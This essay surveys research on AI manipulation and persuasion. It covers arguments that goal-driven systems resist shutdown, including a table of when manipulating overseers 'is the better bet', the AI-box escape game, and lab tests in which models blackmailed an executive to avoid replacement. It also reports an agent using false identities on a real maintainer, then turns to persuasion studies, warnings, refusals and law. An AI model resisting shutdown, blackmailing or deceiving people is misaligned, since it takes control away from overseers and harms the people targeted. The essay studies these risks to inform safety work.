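The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine could seek freedom from interference without valuing it for its own sake, and Nick Bostrom later argued the same. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has money and computers. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, so even though nobody gave it a wish to survive, it has a reason to prevent that, and one way is to influence the people who can switch it off.

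Whether that is worth trying depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose a system can finish its task only if it keeps running, and that a failed attempt at manipulation always leads people to switch it off. If it does nothing, its chance of finishing is 1 − s, where s is the chance that someone switches it off anyway. If it tries manipulation, its chance of finishing is p, the chance that the attempt works. Manipulation is the better bet when p is greater than 1 − s:

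| Chance of a shutdown if the system does nothing | Manipulation is the better bet if its chance of working is |
|---|---|
| 1% | above 99% |
| 50% | above 50% |
| 90% | above 10% |
| 100% | anything above zero |

Nathan intends to erase Ava, so she is in the last row. A chatbot helping someone with a tax return is in the first row or above it, and has no good reason to risk anything. By this argument, trouble is likely mainly where a system expects people to stop it and sees a way to prevent that.

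The calculation also assumes that the task is the system's only goal. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 to the system and manipulating someone subtracts c. Manipulation then has the higher expected value only when p − c is greater than 1 − s. If shutdown is certain (s = 1), manipulation has a 30% chance of success (p = 0.3) and c is 0.5, allowing the shutdown is better. Much of the disagreement about this argument is over whether training can reliably produce a large enough c.

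In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form. They proved that in a broad class of simplified worlds, keeping options open is the best strategy for most possible goals, and this usually means avoiding shutdown. But the theorem applies to ideal planners and counts all possible goals, while developers train imperfect systems towards goals they have chosen. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues had described an exception in 2016. A machine can have good reason to let its user switch it off if it is unsure what the user wants and treats the user's decision as evidence about that.

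### Goals and played roles

Some researchers doubt that a chatbot has goals in the sense the argument requires. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that a chatbot is better understood as playing a character. Its training text contains many stories about machines that fear being switched off, so in a conversation that resembles such a story, it tends to write what a similar character would write.

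Charlotte fits this description well, since her pleas for freedom stopped when the programmer restarted the conversation. A system with a lasting goal of escaping should have pursued it in both conversations, or at least hidden it better.

Shanahan and his co-authors did not find this entirely reassuring. A model with access to email can send the same threat whether it is playing a character that wants to survive or really has that goal, and knowing that the threat was a performance does not help the person who receives it. The difference matters more for predicting what a model will do. Unlike a role, a goal should persist when the wording of the situation changes, and a capable system might conceal it. Developers may be able to train a role away by teaching the model a better one.

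### The AI-box game

Long before chatbots could hold a conversation, people argued about whether a dangerous machine could talk its way out of confinement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, kept meeting people who thought that the builders of such a machine could put it on a sealed computer and simply refuse to release it. He believed the machine would persuade its builders to let it out, and in 2002 he offered to play the machine against anyone who disagreed.

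One of the two players plays the AI, and the other plays the gatekeeper, who alone can let it out. They exchange typed messages for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release it, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. Within the story, the AI player may lie and may promise or threaten anything. Real bribes and threats are against the rules, and the only real stake is a sum the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out. The gatekeeper has to keep talking and can't consult friends, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. Neither player reveals anything but the result unless both agree.

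Yudkowsky won his first two games, with $10 and $20 at stake. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he says people then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two, then stopped because he disliked what losing brought out in him. LessWrong's *AI Boxing* also reports 26 games played by Justin Corwin, and says both men won many but not all of their games.

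Later results are mixed too. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the AI, after an earlier loss, and once as the gatekeeper. In another post that September, Tuxedage reports two more losses. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the LessWrong user Datawitch describes giving in after about four hours, despite having been certain of winning.

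These games are weak evidence about machines, most obviously because a person played the part of the machine every time. Yudkowsky's supporters reply that a superhuman persuader would do better than a person, and they are right if one ever exists. But the gatekeepers also knew that nothing dangerous would happen if they lost. Someone who gives in after a tiring evening, with only $20 and a little pride at stake, might hold out much longer to protect lives.

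There are also only a few dozen known games, and nobody knows how many others went unreported. Tuxedage considers wins by the AI player exceptional. In the comments on Datawitch's post, several people say they won as gatekeepers, and one of them wonders whether such unsurprising results mostly go unpublished. Because players choose which games to announce, the record will overrepresent surprising results such as AI wins.

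The players were unusual as well. At first, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who favoured confining advanced AI and said they could not imagine it persuading them. This was a fair challenge to them but a poor test of how an ordinary engineer would behave. The people who later offered him larger sums seemed to him merely curious. Corwin approached his gatekeepers himself, and Datawitch lived with the person who played the AI.

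Most of the doubts would be easier to settle if outsiders could read the conversations. Yudkowsky keeps his conversations secret because he expects readers to decide that his approach would never have worked on them, and to overlook that a different one might have. He has a point, but secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why a gatekeeper gave in. A gatekeeper who worries about AI might, for example, let the AI out to make others worry too. One reader vouched that Tuxedage's winning game followed the rules. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

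A single honest loss in the games refutes the claim that no words could ever change a determined person's mind. The games can't show how often words would succeed. The experiments in which real models persuaded thousands of people are much better evidence of that, although the participants weren't guarding anything.

### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested what models would do when their instructions conflicted with an employer's plans. In *Agentic Misalignment*, its researchers put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In the best-known version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive with different priorities would replace the model that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The researchers ran this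 scenario many times and counted how often the model threatened to expose him unless he canceled the replacement.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Two other OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often misunderstood the scene. In a version that the researchers adapted for them, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

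These percentages describe one contrived situation. The researchers had placed the damaging secret next to the news of the replacement, in a small set of emails, and had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its goal. This matches the row in the table above where shutdown is certain and any chance of preventing it is worth taking. A real office would have thousands of irrelevant emails and usually a colleague with whom the model could raise its objections. No real executive received a threat, so the tests measured how readily models make threats but not whether those threats would work.

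Other versions of the scene offer evidence about whether the models had goals or were playing roles. In one, the replacement would pursue the same goal as the model it replaced. A model pursuing only that goal should have had little reason to object, but many models still resorted to blackmail. They might have doubted that the replacement would do as well. A simpler explanation is that they were behaving like the threatened machines in stories, which try to survive whatever their mission.

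Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of runs when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in a test. One might expect the opposite if the model were only playing a role. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and deciding to behave well may also have made the model more likely to write that it was in a test. Direct instructions against such behavior lowered the rates, but not to zero.

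Newer Claude models behave differently in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that the Claude 4 models were the first that Anthropic assessed for this sort of behaviour during training, and that this was one of several problems it found. The company then changed its safety training. According to Anthropic's companion post, also called *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation.

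This large improvement suggests that the behaviour was not an unavoidable result of giving a model a goal. It is less clear how far the improvement extends, because the test is famous and a newer model may recognise it. Anthropic accepts that a model may act differently when it recognises an evaluation, and that excluding the runs in which a model says it has recognised one is far from enough to rule this out. The perfect scores also come from one company's models.

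### Why blackmail is not Ava's method

Blackmail is coercion in Allen Wood's sense, because it works through a threat the executive understands. He knows the sender is his opponent, and he can make the threat worthless by telling his colleagues or confessing to his wife.

Caleb believes he is acting freely and for someone he loves. He keeps Ava's secrets from Nathan without her asking, and the plan to reprogram the doors is his own idea. Bringing him to this point takes Ava days, while blackmail requires only a secret and a way to send a message.

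Researchers can spot threats more easily than manipulative friendliness. A threat can be visible in a single email, but a friendly question about someone's family, like those Ava asks in the second session, looks harmless in a transcript and may well be harmless. Because the blackmail test was not designed to detect manipulative friendliness, a model could score perfectly on it and still be inclined to befriend the engineer who decides when to switch it off.

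### Desperation and calm inside a model

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic studied what happens inside a model before it makes such a threat. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues examined how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions, according to *How emotions affect LLMs*, an explanation by Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group. The researchers found patterns in the model's internal numbers that correspond to particular emotions, such as desperation or calm.

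A pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it, so the researchers tested for causation by strengthening some patterns while the model was running, the same technique Kirk and colleagues used to make a chatbot warmer. The test scenario was much like the one from 2025, in which an email assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that an executive involved has a secret. Without this intervention, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the desperation pattern raised the rate, and strengthening the calm pattern lowered it, according to The Decoder.

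The 22% does not contradict the perfect scores of later models. As IT Brief Australia notes, the researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released.

Because the researchers intervened on the patterns directly, this is good evidence that the patterns help to cause the behaviour, but not that the model feels desperate. A novelist needs some grasp of desperation to write a desperate character convincingly, and a model that predicts human writing needs something similar. When the model plays an assistant about to be replaced, its representation of what a desperate person would do can affect its own behaviour.

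The result also makes the distinction between pursuing a goal and playing a role seem less sharp. The model may have been playing a part, but its behavior had a measurable internal cause, and changed when the researchers turned that cause up or down. Anthropic suggests watching for surges in such internal patterns as an early warning. It is not yet clear whether they would warn of a patient, friendly approach like Ava's, which might involve calm rather than desperation.

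### False identities in a security test

All the threats in these studies were made to fictional people. In August 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* that an AI agent had targeted a real person during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agent used false identities to try, unsuccessfully, to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting a harmful change.

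SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests* reports that the agent was running on Claude Mythos 5. It also quotes AISI's warning that the institute's own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet, so the case is a poor guide to how the model behaves for ordinary customers.

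ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) describes the models as having acted on their own. That is fair about the deception, which AISI calls unsanctioned. But the agent deceived people during a test that humans had set, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it wanted freedom or anything else for itself. The case is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, because deceiving a person helped with an unrelated task. It also resembles Ava's position more than it may seem, because Nathan chose her goal too and left the means to her.

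The agent had much less leverage than Ava did. It was pressing a stranger who had no attachment to any of the people it had invented and whose job includes rejecting changes that look wrong.

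## What limits manipulation: resistance, warnings, model refusals and law

The software maintainer in AISI's security test did not give in when the agent used invented identities. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks most attempts at influence fail in much the same way, because people are careful about whom they trust. Sceptics draw much of their case against fears of AI manipulation from his work.

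### Vigilance about whom to trust

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people must have some way of sorting good information from bad. They get most of what they know from others, who may be mistaken or lying. If listening did more harm than good on average, evolution would have favoured people who ignored one another, yet people still listen. Mercier, a co-author of that paper, reviewed the experimental evidence in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and concluded that people do sort information. They compare a message with what they already believe, judge whether its source is competent and means well, and weigh the arguments.

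In a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Mercier gave the example of gazelles that jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. Sick or old gazelles can't do this, so the dogs can treat the jumping as a sign that a chase would be wasted, even though the two animals are enemies. Baby birds have no such honest signal. They all call for food as loudly as they can, so their mother can't tell which needs it most.

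People who can't tell whether a message is honest can keep the opinion they already had. Mercier therefore thinks rejecting good information is a more common mistake than accepting bad information. Someone who refuses vaccines, for example, has usually heard the accurate account and dismissed it. He expects that if AI made misleading content much easier to produce, people would change their minds less often.

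Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, which discusses Mercier's 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, accepts that people are discerning but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. One possible reason for doubt is that a chatbot can easily produce patience and warmth, whereas a weak gazelle can't fake the high jump that shows predators it is fit. Hours of attention from another person are fair evidence of goodwill, because few people would spend that long on someone they didn't care about. A user who applies the same standard to a chatbot will trust it too easily.

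People also can't check a claim against their own knowledge if they know little about the subject. In the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Vigilance can even help a manipulator. Caleb rightly distrusts Nathan, which makes him more willing to believe Ava.

### Campaigns that change few votes

Research on political campaigns, which spend heavily on persuasion, suggests that people are hard to sway. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as letters, phone calls and doorstep visits. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in US general elections was zero. Contact long before an election sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded before voting day.

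Simon and Altay (2025) found in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI did not appear to have the large effects people had predicted on the many elections held in 2024, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. They give several reasons in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, including that the right audience is hard to reach and that microtargeting has limited effect. This is good evidence against the fear that fake content would swing those elections, but weaker evidence about long conversations with chatbots, which later experiments found to be much more persuasive than most campaign material.

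Those experiments paid people for their attention. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, by Simon, raises this objection to the large UK study of political persuasion. Most participants in that study stayed even though they could have left early and kept their fee. But they had already agreed to take part, whereas most people throw campaign leaflets away.

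*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found in survey experiments that chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. In one comparison, people either watched a 30- to 60-second video of an advocate arguing for immigration or chatted with a model for up to 500 seconds. A campaign can show a one-minute video to millions of people who didn't ask for it, but it can't make them chat with a model for eight minutes.

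### From one conversation to a whole population

An example with invented numbers shows how much reach and forgetting matter. Suppose a chatbot moves the people it talks to by 10 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. It reaches 5% of the population, and half of the shift lasts. The average opinion in the population then moves by a quarter of a point:

10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25

Other assumptions give quite different results:

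| Share of people reached | Share of the shift that lasts | Change in the average, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 14% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.7 |

Only the 14% comes from an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this share of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. The calculation also assumes that nobody is campaigning for the other side. If two rival campaigns used the same model, their effects would partly cancel. But people may talk to a chatbot many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

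*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 for each voter persuaded, including the cost of getting people to take part, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. It still concludes that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies, because campaigns could expand their traditional methods much more easily. It expects the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

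### Chatbots that people already talk to

Mercier accepts that conversation can change minds. In the interview, he describes an experiment in which canvassers talked to people at home about trans rights for 20 minutes and had a small but detectable effect. He also thinks the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade many more readers if he could answer each one's objections in person. Mercier doubts anyone could do this for a whole population, because people have so little time. He adds that he doesn't know much about language models.

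This part of Mercier's argument has held up least well. Hundreds of millions of people now choose to talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so chatbot companies already have the attention he considers scarce. Outside campaigns can't easily use that attention, because users choose the subject and the company controls the model. Some campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters instead, but they still have to get people to reply.

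The company itself does not have this difficulty. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind the most persuasive models could tilt a political contest by choosing which positions those models argue for. A company whose chatbot half the country uses would be in the lower rows of the table. Tilting a contest this way would also be a considerable risk for the company, since thousands of users could compare their conversations and notice the pattern.

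A population average can also miss serious harm. Ava needs to influence only one person, because that person can reprogram the doors. A manipulator who targets an engineer or a bank employee likewise needs to reach very few people. When attempts take little money or effort, even a very low success rate can cause serious harm. If one person in a thousand falls for a scam, a model that contacts 100,000 people will deceive about 100 of them.

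### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached general intelligence (Krywko, 2025, *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*). In May 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported the quiz experiment with Claude in *Import AI 414* under the heading "Superpersuasion is here". He counted superhuman persuasion among several once-abstract worries of AI safety researchers that had since come true.

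Mercier thinks there is a limit to how persuasive AI can become. He agreed with his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that even a very advanced AI might end up not much more persuasive than the most persuasive people alive today. A complicated case takes a long time to make, so a machine that wrote the most persuasive book in history would still have to find people willing to read it. Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, also rejects the idea that certain words can unlock a person's mind. He argues that models persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and he welcomes this.

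"Superhuman persuasion" can mean persuading better than the best humans, or being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. The 2026 experiments largely establish the first for typed conversations between strangers about public policy, and for small donations to charity. They offer no support for the second, since more than half of the people who initially opposed a position still did not support it after talking to the AI.

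Future models may persuade better, but they can gain only so much by supplying more facts. In the data from Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. The AI already wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes about eight minutes to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. Conversations usually lasted 14 minutes. Tripling the number of claims would mean about 24 minutes of reading, which few people would tolerate.

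A model might still choose its facts better, or spend weeks winning someone's trust before making its case. Nobody has measured how much more persuasive those methods could make it. A face and a voice might help too, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. Researchers also don't yet know how well models can persuade people to take steps as risky as Caleb's.

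### Warning people in advance

People often resist influence once they recognise it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested whether a short warning is enough to make people resist. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

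The researchers ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. In the first, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's starting opinion, or in a random direction if the person was near the middle of the scale. Only some people read the warning before the conversation.

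Overall, the warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Its effect did not vary significantly across topics or between factual and emotional appeals. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. Trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could easily be chance.

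The reduction is only about two points on the 100-point scale, but it may understate how much persuasion the warning prevented. People with strong opinions often give a slightly milder answer the second time, regardless of what they heard in between. The model nearly always argued for a milder view, so some of the change in both groups would have happened without it, and no warning could prevent that part. However, people who have just read that a machine may manipulate them might be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

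A general warning doesn't identify which arguments deserve suspicion, so it might lead someone to ignore sound medical advice as readily as a misleading claim about housing. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge this and call for research on how to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical about everything. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation, and a permanent notice at the bottom of an app would probably have less effect.

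Telling people they are dealing with a machine seems to help less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Knowing that a speaker is trying to change your mind may be more useful than knowing whether it is a machine. Even so, this offers only partial protection, since voters in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues knew the AI was trying to persuade them and still changed their preferences.

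### Labelling tactics as they appear

A warning can also appear during the conversation and point to particular sentences. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested such an interface, DISARM, with 488 people who asked a language model for advice. The model had a harmful hidden objective in every conversation, but only some participants had the interface.

In the prototype, a label under a suspicious message showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Readers could open the label to see the relevant words highlighted, the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive it could serve. A first version also kept a detailed running list of every tactic beside the chat. The 12 people who tried this version found the list overwhelming and rarely used it, so the researchers removed it and kept the labels.

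In the main experiment, people with the interface moved 78% less towards the model's objective than people without it. They also saw the advice as more biased and the model as less reliable and less well-intentioned. This reduction is larger than the warning's, but the studies used different models, topics and measures, so the comparison doesn't prove that labels work better.

The model in the early trials was so pushy that participants often noticed the manipulation themselves and lost interest in the labels. The researchers had to make the model subtler for the main experiment.

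The experiment can't show how often the interface would wrongly label honest advice, because every participant talked to a manipulative model. Frequent false alarms could teach people to ignore the labels or to distrust everything a chatbot writes. Accurate detection is also difficult, and the automatic methods that Shen and colleagues tested gave scores unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. A company that makes money from manipulative replies has little reason to label them, so the labels might have to come from an independent tool such as a browser extension.

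### Models that refuse to persuade

Developers can also train a model to refuse. In August 2025, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, published a test of whether models will try to persuade a user of a statement when told to. The statements range from "cake is better than pie" to arguments for joining a terrorist group. Leading models almost always refused direct requests for help with a crime, but many readily tried to persuade another person to commit one. Even the most cautious model attempted persuasion in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

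*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 now refused nearly all the clearly harmful requests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro attempted almost all of them, including requests to promote mass murder and child sexual abuse. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted 35%.

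Gemini attempted about 90% of the clearly harmful requests when set to do little reasoning before answering, and about 25% when set to do more. The researchers also tried removing two sentences from the instructions, one describing the exercise as research and the other urging the model to try as hard as possible. Gemini still attempted 75% of the requests. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash attempted fewer than Gemini 3 Pro.

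The February figures may be a poor guide to current models, because these companies have since released newer ones and the rates for successive versions of Gemini Pro had risen and fallen sharply over the previous year. Still, the figures show that developers can get a model to refuse nearly all such requests, and that more capable models are not necessarily safer.

Refusals were much rarer on less extreme topics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to promote conspiracy theories or to argue for undermining human control of AI. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to strengthen such beliefs, so requiring accuracy may be useful where banning the whole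 topic would be too broad.

Refusal works only when the model detects that a request is harmful. An instruction to recommend one supplement over another resembles an ordinary business request, and Gemini followed such instructions in the DeepMind experiment. When a model has learned in training to flatter users, it does so without being asked, so there is no request to refuse. People can also download an open model and train it further, which may remove its refusals.

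### Two companies' opposite decisions

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published documents describing which abilities in a model would lead them to add safeguards or delay its release. In 2025 Google DeepMind added manipulation to its document, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its own.

Google DeepMind introduced its threshold in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. It reported that the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but said it had no evidence that the model was better at manipulating.

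Kowal and colleagues dispute the second part. On one measure, the average odds that Gemini changed someone's mind had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5, but the study was too small to distinguish this from chance. They think the most likely explanation is that the new model is more effective. The data support this only weakly, but Kowal and colleagues are right that such an imprecise study can't provide much reassurance.

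More participants would solve that problem, but researchers still couldn't test for real harm directly. Someone has to judge whether a model that can influence a choice between two invented supplements could also cause severe harm on a large scale, and Google DeepMind makes that judgement about its own models.

OpenAI listed persuasion as a risk in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. It dropped persuasion in April 2025, saying it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework now focuses on abilities that could cause severe harm suddenly or irreversibly.

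That is a reasonable distinction if persuasion causes harm slowly enough for a company to notice and respond. But it means the framework no longer sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users came out less than two weeks later. The old category probably would not have prevented that update, because the category concerned how well a model could change people's opinions, and the update made the model too ready to agree with them.

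### The European ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and has the same harm requirement. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

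The harm condition excludes much behaviour that people would call manipulative. When Jessie, the companion chatbot in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, hinted that it had one more thing to say, people stayed about 80 seconds longer, which no regulator would call significant harm. The case would be stronger if the same tactic kept a teenager awake every night for months, because the Act's preamble says that harm can build up over time. Regulators would still have to show that the chatbot was responsible, which is also the hardest question in the lawsuits over young users' deaths.

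Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests of a model before its release should cover more than harmful outcomes. They separate harm in the process, which occurs whenever someone tries to get around a person's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, such as a bad decision. Developers can look for manipulative attempts before release, but the worst outcomes may appear only afterwards. Small harms to individuals might also add up to a large one for society. These are good reasons for broader testing but weaker reasons for a broader ban, which could make a company liable for a guilt-inducing sentence that affected nobody.

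Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess their most advanced models for four main risks, including harmful manipulation. The description of that risk mentions attempts to influence large populations or individual decision-makers in high-stakes positions, who would include an engineer with Caleb's access. Signing is voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused.

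### Rules for companion chatbots

Some US states have passed laws aimed at companion chatbots. New York's, in effect since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's law, in effect since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. California's law also allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

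The suicide procedures address the failure that many of the families' lawsuits allege. The reminders are less promising as protection against manipulation. Caleb always knows that Ava is a machine, and the programmer who fell for Charlotte knew that she was one too. A reminder may help someone who is confused about this, as Thongbue Wongbandue apparently was, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from pleading with users to stay. An early version of the California bill would have restricted features that encourage excessive use, such as unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed that part before passing the bill.

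China regulates emotional influence more directly. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. The draft prohibited companies from designing such services to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or make them dependent. It also banned using "emotional traps" to push people into unreasonable decisions, and required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Rules on these services took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly beforehand, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026) that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing some of their human-like chatbots.
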